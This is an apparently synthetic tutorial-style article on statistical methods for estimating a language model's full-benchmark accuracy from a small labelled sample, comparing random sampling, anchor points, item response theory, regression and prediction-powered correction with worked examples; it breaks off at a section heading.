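# Estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from a small labelled sample of items

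## The full-benchmark score and the plain sample mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. On many benchmarks, running the model on every item and grading every answer now costs more than evaluators can spend, so they test the model on a small random sample and estimate the full score from that. They usually also have some information about the other items, such as earlier models' results or cheap marks from an automatic grader. This information can make the estimate more precise, but it is often wrong in a consistent direction, and much of the research in this field is about using it without biasing the estimate. Researchers compare these methods with the plain average of the sample, which uses none of this information.

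Suppose a benchmark has N items and an evaluator wants to score one model on it, the target model. Write yᵢ for the model's outcome on item i, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The full-benchmark accuracy is the mean of these outcomes:

θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat the outcomes as fixed numbers that nobody has looked at yet. The outcomes are like the colours of black and white marbles in a jar, and chance enters only through which marbles the evaluator draws. The n items whose outcomes the evaluator observes make up the labelled sample.

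### What a label costs

Finding out one outcome means running the model and grading its answer, and either step can be the more expensive one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) has figures for both. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, with tools), cost about $40,000 in total. That is under two dollars a run, but a single pass over one of its benchmarks can cost $2,829. On PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, one attempt costs about $400 and grading it with a small model costs $66. Grading it with a stronger model would cost about $830, twice the price of the attempt.

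Sometimes the model's answers already exist and only the grades are missing. For example, a hospital might have thousands of a model's replies to patients but only enough money for a doctor to grade two hundred. The sampling arithmetic is the same as when the evaluator is limiting the number of model runs. An automatic grader can help predict the score of an existing answer, but if the model hasn't been run on an item, the prediction has to come from other models' records.

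The number of labels is only a rough measure of cost, because some items cost much more to run than others. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that an average item from one task about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much to run as a multiple-choice question on world religions. The formulas below nevertheless count items rather than cost.

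### This benchmark, or tasks like these?

θ is the model's accuracy on one list of questions. Often people instead want to know how well the model would do on the wider population of similar questions that the list represents. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

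The same data can be used to estimate both benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own items, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be the same number, but their error bars differ. An evaluator who labels every item knows the benchmark accuracy exactly but is still unsure of the generalized accuracy, because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that the textbook error bar was much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is unclear which would do better on similar questions.

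*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Every run on that benchmark scores exactly 50%, yet on 1,000 problems the textbook formula gives an error bar of about ±3 points. Ye also cites a study of coding tests with repeated runs, in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as needed for the fixed problems but only about half as wide as needed for new ones. It was too narrow for new problems because pooling counts ten answers to one problem as answers to ten different problems.

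The right target depends on the use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen population, because an evaluator usually cares about the underlying skill. Wu and colleagues object that benchmark writers pick questions by hand, often because they are tricky, so the set may not represent what users ask. That seems a good reason to be careful with claims about generalized accuracy. The objection does not apply to the full-benchmark score θ, because its definition does not depend on where the questions came from. θ is the target from here on.

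Many models give different answers when asked the same question twice, which complicates both targets. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that labelling every item removes the error from sampling items but not the randomness in the model's output. Here yᵢ is the outcome of the one answer that the evaluator would record, so θ is the score of one complete run. A second complete run would usually score close to the first. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the run-to-run standard deviation for 10,000 items is about 0.4 points. Estimating the average over many runs means paying for each run, and eight runs would raise the $40,000 leaderboard bill to $320,000.

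### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule that turns a labelled sample into a guess at θ. To judge one, imagine repeating the whole procedure many times on the same model and the same benchmark, with a fresh random sample each time. The bias is the average guess minus θ, and an estimator with zero bias is unbiased. The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average, and its square root is the standard error. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of the guesses from θ itself, and it combines the other two:

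mean squared error = bias² + variance

To see why, we can write each error as the difference between the guess and the average guess, plus the difference between the average guess and θ. When we square this sum and average it over the repetitions, the cross term is zero because the first difference averages to zero.

With few labels, a biased rule can have a smaller error than plain random sampling. A rule whose estimates are 3 points too low on average, with a standard error of 1 point, has a typical error of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 points. On a benchmark of 10,000 items that a model gets 70% right, plain random sampling needs about 206 labels to match it. Collecting more labels keeps reducing the error of the random sample, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the 3-point bias.

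### The mean of a simple random sample

In a simple random sample every set of n different items has the same chance of being the one the evaluator draws. The estimate is the share of correct answers in the sample, ȳ. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines. Each item has the same chance n/N of landing in the sample, and then contributes yᵢ/n to the mean, so

average of ȳ over draws = Σ (n/N)(yᵢ/n) = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = θ

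The proof requires only that the sample was drawn at random, so it holds for any model, any item difficulty and any sample size.

The variance takes a little more work. Let Iᵢ be 1 if item i lands in the sample and 0 otherwise, and write f for n/N. Each Iᵢ has variance f(1 − f). Any two of them have covariance −f(1 − f)/(N − 1), which is negative because an item that takes a place in the sample leaves one fewer for the others. Adding up all the terms gives

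variance of ȳ = (1 − n/N) · S²/n, where S² = Σ (yᵢ − θ)² / (N − 1)

For outcomes of 0 and 1, S² is θ(1 − θ) apart from a negligible factor of N/(N − 1). The finite-population factor, (1 − n/N), is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the benchmark and falls to zero when every item is labelled (n = N). Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which appears in Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977).

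The evaluator does not know θ and has to estimate the variance from the sample too. The exact version, the one that is right on average, has n − 1 in it:

estimated variance = (1 − n/N) · ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The variance estimate divides by n − 1 because the sample's outcomes lie a little closer to their own mean than to θ, so dividing by n would give a slightly low estimate. Miller's general formula for the standard error also uses n − 1, but the common shortcut √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n) omits the 1. At n = 100 the two standard errors differ by half a percent.

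### A worked example

Suppose a target model's true accuracy on a benchmark of N = 10,000 items is 70%. An evaluator who does not know this labels a random sample of 100 items and finds 74 correct. The standard error of the sample mean is √(0.99 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 9 points, either way. Using the observed 74% in place of the true 70%, the evaluator would compute a standard error of 4.4 points and report an interval of roughly 65% to 83%, which contains the true accuracy. The 4-point error is not unusual, since more than four in ten such samples would be off by at least that much.

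The simple interval is good enough here, though it can fail with small samples or scores near 0 or 100% ("Confidence intervals and when they can be trusted"). What happens to it as the evaluator labels more of the benchmark depends on the target:

| Items labelled | 95% interval for these 10,000 items | 95% interval for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.94 points | ±8.98 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.69 | ±2.84 |
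| 5,000 | ±0.90 | ±1.27 |
| 9,000 | ±0.30 | ±0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0 | ±0.90 |

With 100 labels, the evaluator's choice of target makes no practical difference to the error bar. With 9,000, using the formula for the wrong target makes the error bar three times too wide or too narrow.

Narrowing the error bar from ±9 to ±3 points takes about 820 labels instead of 100, and narrowing it to ±1 takes about 4,470, nearly half the benchmark. The same error bars for accuracy on the wider population take about 900 and 8,070 labels. Without the finite-population factor, cutting the error bar to a third always takes nine times as many labels.

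Results on real benchmarks agree with these calculations. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured the average error of random samples on 44 text benchmarks. Samples of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the items had average errors of 7.37, 4.60, 3.17, 2.11 and 1.05 points. These are almost exactly in the proportions the variance formula predicts, 7 to 4.4 to 3 to 2 to 1. Without the finite-population factor, the formula would predict that the error falls by a factor of 1.6 between 20% and 50%, but the measured error halved.

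On ten agent benchmarks, the errors were nearly twice as large when the same share of items was labelled, at 13.3 points for a 2% sample. Precision depends mostly on the number of labels, so the percentage labelled is a poor guide to it. A 2% sample contains 200 labels if the benchmark has 10,000 items, but only 6 if it has 300.

The paper also warns that while most random samples give estimates close to the full-benchmark score, a few are far off, and these tend to be off for every model at once. Current models find much the same items easy, so a sample that happens to be easy makes all of their scores too high, and testing more models on it does not average the error away. Unbiasedness means that the sample mean equals the full-benchmark score on average over many samples, but the evaluator has only one sample.

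### Why unbiasedness matters

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 72% on a test of dangerous skills, and a new model's full score would be 74%. The earlier rule, whose estimates are 3 points too low on average with a standard error of 1 point, puts the model below the line in 84% of draws. Its error bar reflects only the spread of the estimates, so it doesn't show the bias. A plain random sample of 1,000 items puts the model below the line about 6% of the time. A sample of only 100 items does so about a third of the time, but its wide error bar shows that the question is still open, and more labels would settle it. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that badly calibrated uncertainty leads to overconfidence and poor deployment decisions.

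Published scores have a similar problem, because readers use them to compare models and the gaps are often small. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. A method whose bias differs from model to model can reorder such a leaderboard without anyone noticing.

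The guarantee also requires the evaluator to draw the sample only once, by a rule fixed beforehand. An evaluator who draws ten samples of 100 items and publishes the best result will report about 77% on average for the 70% model, even though each of the ten estimates is unbiased.

### Doing better than the plain mean

An error bar of ±9 points from 100 labels is wide, and much research tries to narrow it. Some of this work uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. It assigns each model an ability and each item a difficulty, then uses a few answers to infer how the model would do on the rest. Krumdick and colleagues used a version of it to predict scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error under 7 points after 16 items. Other methods pick a handful of representative items and weight each by the size of the group it represents, or train a predictor on the results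 of earlier models. The accuracy of all these methods depends on how good the fitted statistical model is, or on how well the chosen items represent the others.

Methods from survey statistics keep the random sample and use predictions only to reduce its noise ("Correcting the predictions with the labelled sample"). Their names include prediction-powered inference, the difference estimator, model-assisted estimation and control variates. Related methods sample informative items more often and reweight the results, or stop labelling once the interval is narrow enough.

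In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on estimating benchmark accuracy from a sample of items, up to August 2026, and found that the field has grown rapidly since 2024. They also concluded that plain random sampling can remain competitive with much more elaborate ways of choosing items.

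## Estimating the score from predictions alone

Public leaderboards record which items hundreds of earlier models got right. Because models tend to get the same items right, an evaluator can label a few items for the target model and use the records of these reference models to predict its results on the rest. This prediction-only estimate tends to vary less than the mean of a small random sample, but the procedure does not correct for predictions that are too high or too low overall.

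### Items that stand in for others

If every earlier model that solved item 12 also solved item 873, running a new model on both looks wasteful. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, used this redundancy to choose items:

1. For every pair of items, compute how strongly the reference models' confidence in the right answer to one item correlates with their confidence on the other.
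2. Pick a handful of items, the anchor points, so that every other item correlates as strongly as possible with one of them.
3. Assign each item to its closest anchor, and weight each anchor by its group's share of the benchmark.
4. Run the target model on the anchors alone and take the weighted average.

If anchor c stands for N_c of the N items, the estimate is

estimate = Σ (N_c / N) · y_c

Suppose three anchors stand for 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 items. A target model that solves the first two and fails the third gets an estimate of 80%. Real anchor sets are larger, and the original method averages the model's confidence in the right answer, so its estimates are less coarse.

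The proof that a random sample's mean is unbiased relied on every item having the same chance of being in the sample. Here an algorithm picks the anchors and the other items have no chance of being picked, so there is no random draw to average over. Suppose the target model solves the first anchor but only 60% of the 5,000 items it represents, which are half the benchmark. That group adds 50 points to the estimate instead of 30, and repeating the procedure with the same anchors gives the same 20-point error.

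Vivek and colleagues mainly wanted to rank models. From 87 combinations of model and prompt on six language tasks, they chose ten at random as reference models and ranked the other 77 using 1 to 30 anchors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking at every sample size, the weighted anchors scored 0.61 and random items 0.53. On larger samples, however, the anchors could do worse than random items.

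### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, the method from school exams, describes the chance that a model solves an item with a curve. The two-parameter version is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − d)))

where t is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Difficulty sets where the curve lies, since a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Discrimination sets how steep the curve is. For a model one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance is 73% if the discrimination is 1 and 95% if it is 3. One unit below, it is 27% or 5%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the theory to AI systems, treating each task or video game as an item. Nobody observes these parameters directly, so researchers have to estimate them from a table of results.

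Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, turned this into an estimate of the full score. They fit the difficulty and discrimination of every item to the reference models' outcomes. Then they hold those fixed, find the ability that best explains the target model's labelled outcomes, and compute its chance on each remaining item:

estimate = (number of labelled items correct + sum of the chances on unlabelled items) / N

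(Their full version gives each model several abilities instead of one.) The last step matters because ability differs from accuracy. According to *Position* (2025), two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination.

The same feature can bias the estimated score. Write pᵢ for the predicted chance on item i. The best-fitting ability is the one at which

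Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

over the labelled items. The errors cancel after weighting by discrimination, but the score depends on the unweighted errors. Suppose half the items have discrimination 2 and half have 0.5. The target model does 5 points worse than its curve on the first half and 20 points better on the second. The weighted errors cancel exactly (2 × −5 + 0.5 × 20 = 0), yet the estimate is 7.5 points too low. Collecting more labels would not reveal this, because the fitted ability would stay the same.

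The item parameters are also uncertain, and labelling more items for the target model does not improve them. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of reference models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Fewer models are enough if their records contain probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a reliable fit needs hundreds or thousands of reference models.

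### Regression to the full score

An evaluator can also predict the full score directly. Each reference model supplies one training example, made up of its outcomes on n chosen items and its known full score. A regression finds the weights in

predicted score = w₀ + w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ

and the evaluator then puts in the target model's n outcomes. With 30 reference models and several hundred items, many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Ridge regression settles the choice by penalising large weights.

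The n items can be a random draw, as in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026). In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) instead select items whose outcomes are strongly related to the full score but only weakly related to each other, and these are mostly of medium difficulty. The paper's regression also gives weights to pairs of items, since solving both may be more informative about the full score than the two successes counted separately.

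A variant in *Learning More from Less* (2026) predicts the target model's outcome on each unlabelled item. It fits a line on the labelled items that predicts the outcome from the share of reference models that solved the item, then applies that line to the unlabelled items.

In the direct version, the bias comes from weights learned from the reference models. The penalty also pulls predictions towards the reference models' average score. As a result, Bowyer and colleagues' own method predicted scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Any model that solves every chosen item gets the same prediction, however well it does on harder items outside the set. Drawing the items at random does not remove the bias, because the average prediction over many draws still depends on the learned weights.

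### An error that a larger benchmark does not shrink

The target model in the earlier example gets 70% of 10,000 items right. If predictions based on weaker reference models average 60%, some will be too high and others too low. These errors largely cancel in the average, leaving the 10-point error that the items share. On a benchmark of 100,000 similar items, the mean prediction would still be about 60% and the true accuracy about 70%.

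An evaluator who treated the 10,000 predictions as real outcomes would report an interval of 59% to 61%. With 100,000 items the interval would narrow to 59.7% to 60.3% but still be centred on the same wrong value. In the 10,000-item case, replacing predictions with real outcomes on 100 labelled items moves the estimate only to about 60.1%, because the error remains in the other 9,900 predictions. A random sample of just 21 labelled items, used without predictions, also has a typical error of 10 points.

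If the labelled items are a random sample, the evaluator can use them to estimate the predictions' average error and correct for it (see "Correcting the predictions with the labelled sample"). Blended estimates instead keep some of the bias to reduce variance.

### Blending the two estimates

Maia Polo and colleagues combine the item-response estimate with the weighted mean of the labelled outcomes:

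blend = w × (weighted mean of labelled outcomes) + (1 − w) × (item-response estimate)

w = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

Here b is the bias of the item-response estimate, σ² is the variance of a single outcome and n is the number of labels. The formula assumes that the labelled mean is unbiased and that the item-response estimate has no variance. The blend's mean squared error is then w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²b², which this value of w minimizes. As n grows, w approaches 1 and the blend's bias approaches 0.

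Suppose the evaluator's 100 random labels gave 74% and the predictions average 60%. The variance σ²/n is 0.21/100 = 0.0021, and b² is 0.1² = 0.01. So w is 0.01/0.0121, or about 0.83, and the blend is 0.83 × 74 + 0.17 × 60, or about 71.6%. Over many samples the blend would average 68.3%, which is 1.7 points below the true accuracy of 70%, but its typical error is 4.2 points, against 4.6 for the sample alone. The sample alone would need about 21 more labels to match that error.

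The gain is much larger when the predictions are better. If they average 67%, the bias is 3 points, and the blend is as precise as 333 random labels. But an evaluator has to estimate b without knowing the true score. Maia Polo and colleagues fit their model to some of the reference models and measure how far off its predictions are for the others. This gives the typical bias for models like the reference models, and the target model's bias may be larger:

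| Bias the evaluator assumes | Actual bias | Weight on the 100 labels | Typical error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.83 | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 7.1 |

In the last row the evaluator would have done better to ignore the predictions.

When the labelled items are anchors, Maia Polo and colleagues divide σ² by 4 because they assume that anchors halve the standard error. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighting formula without any reference models. A language model rates each item on 16 skills, such as logical reasoning, and the predictions come from those ratings. With 0.25% of the items on a public leaderboard, the method's average error was 3.2 points.

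*tinyBenchmarks* tested older models but had a large influence on later work. It mainly used the results of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores, with 75% of the models for fitting and 25% for testing. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, its estimates from 100 items differed from the true scores by about 2 points on average. For a model that gets 70% right, accuracy on a random sample of 100 items would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and random sampling would need roughly 230 more labels to match the method's error.

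The test models mostly resembled the reference models. One split was random, and the other tested on the most recent quarter of the models. The error on those recent models stayed near 2 points, though most models in both groups were general-purpose ones from the same leaderboard. On 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance or code, anchors chosen from right-or-wrong patterns did noticeably worse, while those chosen with item response theory did only slightly worse. The researchers warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause larger errors, and advised refitting with newer models from time to time.

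### Small groups of items

Sometimes an evaluator wants a score for every topic in a benchmark, and some topics have only ten questions. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, handle this with an empirical Bayes estimator, which takes the strength of its prior assumptions from the data. A regression predicts the accuracy on each topic from features such as the topic's text and the model's confidence. The estimator then blends the prediction with the topic's own sample mean:

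estimate = [A / (A + σ²)] × (topic mean) + [σ² / (A + σ²)] × (prediction)

Here σ² is the variance of the topic's mean. A is the average squared gap between predictions and topic means, minus the part due to sampling noise, and is set to zero if the result is negative. A plays the same role as b² in the *tinyBenchmarks* formula, but is estimated from many topics at once.

Suppose the prediction is 60%, predictions typically miss by 10 points (A = 0.01), and the model gets 8 of 10 questions right on a topic. The variance of the topic's mean is 0.016, so the mean gets a weight of 0.38 and the estimate is 67.7%. If the model instead gets 160 of 200 right, the weight rises to 0.93 and the estimate to 78.5%.

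Fogliato and colleagues tested this on four small language models and a range of question sets, drawing 1,000 repeated samples from each. They measured mean squared error averaged over topics. The blend's error was 30% lower than that of the sample means and 20% lower than that of the regression. Its 95% intervals were 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, although their coverage was sometimes nearer 90%. The blend did worse than the sample means on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks with many questions each. Its error there was 1.6 thousandths, against 1.0 for the sample means and 19.5 for the regression alone. The predictions came mostly from the tested models' own results on other topics, so patterns from old models could do little to distort a new model's score.

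### Tests from 2026

Bowyer and colleagues tested their regression mainly on models like those it had learned from. They took the results of up to 448 models on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, fitted on 15 to 50 models spread across the range of scores, and tested on the rest. They counted both a small prediction error and a correct ranking as success. They also ran a harder test, in which the reference models came from the weaker half of the leaderboard and the test models from the top 30%. The typical errors below, in points, are for seven benchmarks, 30 reference models and 10% of the items:

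| Method | Test models like the reference models | Test models stronger than the reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* blend | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Regression on selected items | 1.9 | 11.4 |

The regression was best in the first test but three times worse than random sampling in the second. Holding out a whole family of models, such as all the Qwen models, barely affected it, so in these tests it handled models from an unfamiliar developer far better than models of unfamiliar strength. Only one method, which used a correction term, beat the random sample on the stronger models. The section "Target models unlike the reference models" covers a separate test of such shifts, with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks.

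BayesAME, by Cordero Encinar and colleagues, performed better on strong models. It sorts the items into groups that have identical records across the reference models. Each group's predicted score starts as the reference models' average on that group, and groups with similar records get correlated predictions. Every new label updates the prediction for its own group and for similar ones. Labelling stops once the estimate has settled and its uncertainty interval is narrower than a limit the evaluator chose.

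The researchers tested the method on seven benchmarks with ten target models. In the easier setting, they chose the ten at random from the available models. In the harder setting, they chose the ten best and removed the next 20% of models to leave a gap between the targets and the rest. They measured the method's error at all sample sizes, from one item to the full benchmark, and gave more weight to errors at larger samples.

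With half the available reference models, BayesAME was more accurate than the random sample in all 24 comparisons. On GPQA, with right-or-wrong scores, its error was 20% lower for randomly chosen target models and 16% lower for the ten best models. A regression on random items had a 30% higher error than the random sample for randomly chosen targets, and a nearly five times higher error for the best models. Item response theory without blending did worse than the random sample in 11 of 12 right-or-wrong comparisons. This seems to conflict with the *tinyBenchmarks* result, but the measure here gives most weight to large samples, where a fixed bias matters most, and the fits used fewer reference models.

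BayesAME's robustness only partly supports prediction-only estimates. When many items share the same record, it switches to random sampling and adjusts the sample mean for groups that the draw over- or under-represented, which is a kind of corrected estimate. It did this in 7 of the 12 right-or-wrong comparisons. In the other five, it relied on its predictions for unlabelled items and still beat the random sample.

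### When a stable bias is cheap

Developers often compare many versions of one model, such as snapshots saved during training, and mostly want to know which is better. A bias that is the same for every version cancels out of that comparison. Suppose two versions have true accuracies of 70% and 72%. If each is tested on a separate random sample of 100 items, the better one scores higher only 62% of the time. With a method that underestimates both by 3 points on average and has a standard error of 1 point, the better one scores higher 92% of the time, assuming the two errors are independent. Testing both versions on the same random items would narrow this gap, because both would get the same mix of easy and hard items.

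Bowyer and colleagues had this use in mind. Their regression put 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order when the test models resembled the reference models, compared with 12% for a random sample. When the test models were stronger than the reference models, the regression's error rate rose to 24%, while the random sample's stayed at 12%.

Reference results from public leaderboards are free, but a developer with a new private benchmark would have to run dozens of models on every item before saving anything. This makes most sense if the developer will evaluate many similar models later. Even then, a training change that mainly improves accuracy on items outside the chosen set could go unnoticed in every later comparison.

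## Correcting the predictions with the labelled sample

When the labelled items are a random sample, their outcomes show how far off the predictions are on average. Adding that average error to the mean prediction gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ pᵢ over all items + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) over the labelled items

Here pᵢ is the prediction for item i. In the running example, the predictions average 60% over the 10,000 items and 66% over the 100 labelled ones. The target model solved 74 of the labelled items, so the predictions were 8 points too low on the sample, and the corrected estimate is 60 + (74 − 66) = 68%. The true accuracy is 70%, so the corrected estimate is off by 2 points, the sample mean by 4 and the mean prediction by 10.

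The improvement comes from adjusting for how easy or hard the sample is. The predictions average 6 points higher on the sample than on the benchmark, which suggests that the sample is easier. Subtracting those 6 points from the sample mean of 74% gives 68% again. This works even if the predictions are too high or too low overall, as long as they tend to be higher on the items that the target model solves.

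### Why the estimate is unbiased

Write eᵢ for the error yᵢ − pᵢ. Every outcome is its prediction plus its error, so

θ = (mean prediction over all N items) + (mean error over all N items)

The evaluator knows the mean prediction exactly, because predictions exist for every item. The mean error is an average of N fixed numbers, and the evaluator sees a random n of them. The earlier proof that a sample mean is unbiased requires only that each item has the same chance n/N of selection, so it also holds for errors, which can be fractions or negative. Over repeated draws, the mean of the labelled errors therefore averages to the true mean error, and the corrected estimate averages to θ.

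*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same argument to opinion polls, where a model predicts everyone's answers and a small human survey is used to correct the predictions.

The proof holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, provided that the evaluator draws the items at random with known probabilities, the predictions do not depend on which items are drawn, and the labels are the true outcomes.

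The guarantee fails if some items have no chance of being drawn. Suppose an evaluator labels only items that run quickly, which make up 8,000 of the 10,000. On these the predictions average 65% and the model scores 80%, so the predictions are 15 points too low. On the 2,000 slow items the predictions average 40% and the model scores 30%, so they are 10 points too high. The predictions average 60% over all items, so the corrected estimate averages 60 + 15 = 75%, and labelling more quick items doesn't change that. The true accuracy is 70%, so the corrected estimate is still better than the plain mean of the quick items, which averages 80%. If the slow items had a smaller but nonzero chance of selection, and the evaluator knew that chance, reweighting the errors would remove the bias ("Choosing informative items and correcting for the choice").

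Changing the predictions after the draw can be worse. An evaluator who has labelled 100 items might replace the predictions for those items with the known outcomes. The errors on the labelled items are then all zero, and so is the correction. The result is the uncorrected 60.1% from the previous section, almost 10 points too low.

The correction does not remove errors in the labels. If the true accuracy is 70% and a grader marks one in ten wrong answers as correct, grading the whole benchmark would give 73%, and the corrected estimate also averages 73%, however good the predictions are. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) gives an example from a question-answering dataset. The reference answer to a question about when a fetus's movements can first be felt was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong. Two systems that gave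 the same answer got full marks from an automatic comparison with the reference, but human judges marked them wrong. An evaluator who took labels from that comparison would have had no way to notice the error.

### What bad predictions do

If every prediction is 100%, the estimate is 100 + (74 − 100) = 74%, the plain sample mean. Any constant prediction gives the same result.

Predictions that point the wrong way make the estimate less precise. Suppose someone mixes up the columns, so that each prediction pᵢ becomes 1 − pᵢ. The predictions now average 40% overall and 34% on the sample, and the estimate is 40 + (74 − 34) = 80%. The sample was too easy, so its mean was already too high, and the correction pushes the estimate further up. When a sample is too hard, the correction pushes the estimate further down. The average over many draws is therefore still 70%, but the individual estimates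 vary more than plain sample means do. A weight λ on the predictions protects against this, and "How much precision the correction gains" explains how to choose it.

The corrected estimate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. If the predicted accuracy is 90% on the whole benchmark and 80% on the sample, and the model answers 95 of the 100 sampled items correctly, the corrected estimate is 90 + (95 − 80) = 105%. Reporting 100% instead is sensible for one model, but it introduces a slight downward bias because it lowers estimates above 100% and leaves the rest unchanged.

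### One estimator under several names

Researchers in different fields have written this estimator in different ways:

| Arrangement | Running example |
|---|---|
| Mean prediction on all items + mean error on the sample | 60 + (74 − 66) = 68 |
| Sample mean − (mean prediction on the sample − mean prediction on all items) | 74 − (66 − 60) = 68 |
| Sample mean + (N − n)/N × (mean prediction on unlabelled items − mean prediction on the sample) | 74 + 0.99 × (59.94 − 66) = 68 |
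| Real outcomes for labelled items, and predictions raised by the sample's mean error for the others, averaged over all N | (74 + 5,934 + 792) / 10,000 = 68% |

Survey statisticians call this method the difference estimator, and Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues. They used it for problems such as estimating average income from a small survey when a register lists the age and address of the whole population. It belongs to a family called model-assisted estimation, which goes back to regression methods of the 1940s. An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, explain that these methods are called model-assisted because the model improves the precision, while the random draw justifies the result.

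In computer simulation, the second arrangement is called a control variate. This is a quantity with a known true average that an experimenter measures alongside the quantity of interest. If its average in a sample is too high, the average of the quantity of interest is probably too high as well.

Chaganty and colleagues brought control variates to the evaluation of language systems. They estimated the average human judgement of a system's answers with the help of automatic metrics, which score every answer by comparing it with a reference text. In tests on 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, the metrics reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7–13%. The metrics correlated poorly with human judgements of individual answers (the correlation was 0.31 for one question-answering system), and people also disagreed with each other. They also proved that no other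 unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. A different unbiased estimator would therefore not have reduced the number of judgements further, though a better metric or more consistent judges could have.

*Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the benchmark problem because it estimates the score of one fixed test set. A professional rater scores 5% to 50% of the translated segments, and the estimator predicts the average score the rater would have given all of them. For Chinese–English, the estimate from plain random sampling was off by 0.290 points on a 25-point scale. Control variates based on automatic metrics reduced the error to 0.246, and spreading the sample evenly across documents as well reduced it to 0.224.

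*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and was aimed at scientific uses, such as drawing conclusions from predicted protein structures. It calls the average error the "rectifier" and extends the method from averages to medians and regression coefficients. Mozer argues that later work has not fully acknowledged the method's roots in survey sampling, although the 2023 paper did say that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. Mozer also points out that, in practice, survey statisticians estimate the average of a fixed list, like benchmark accuracy, while prediction-powered inference usually estimates the average of a wider population, like generalized accuracy.

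Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, use the name augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which comes from research on missing data. Here the unlabelled outcomes are the missing data, and an item's propensity is its chance of being observed. *No Free Lunch* (2025) likewise describes prediction-powered inference as a special case of AIPW. Zhang and colleagues' formula is the third arrangement in the table, with the factor written as 1/(1 + n/(N − n)), which simplifies to (N − n)/N.

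The factor matters when the sample is a large part of the benchmark. Prediction-powered inference in its original form takes the mean prediction from a separate unlabelled set. Using it on a benchmark's unlabelled items without the factor gives 67.9% in the running example, close to 68%. If half the benchmark is labelled, however, leaving out the factor doubles the adjustment. The estimate stays unbiased but gives the predictions twice the intended weight.

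The term "bias-calibrated" has its own meaning in survey statistics. *Bias-calibrated estimation from sample surveys containing outliers* (Welsh and Ronchetti, 1998) uses it for estimates of a population total when the sample contains a few extreme values that represent others like them in the population.

### Fitting the predictions on the labels that correct them

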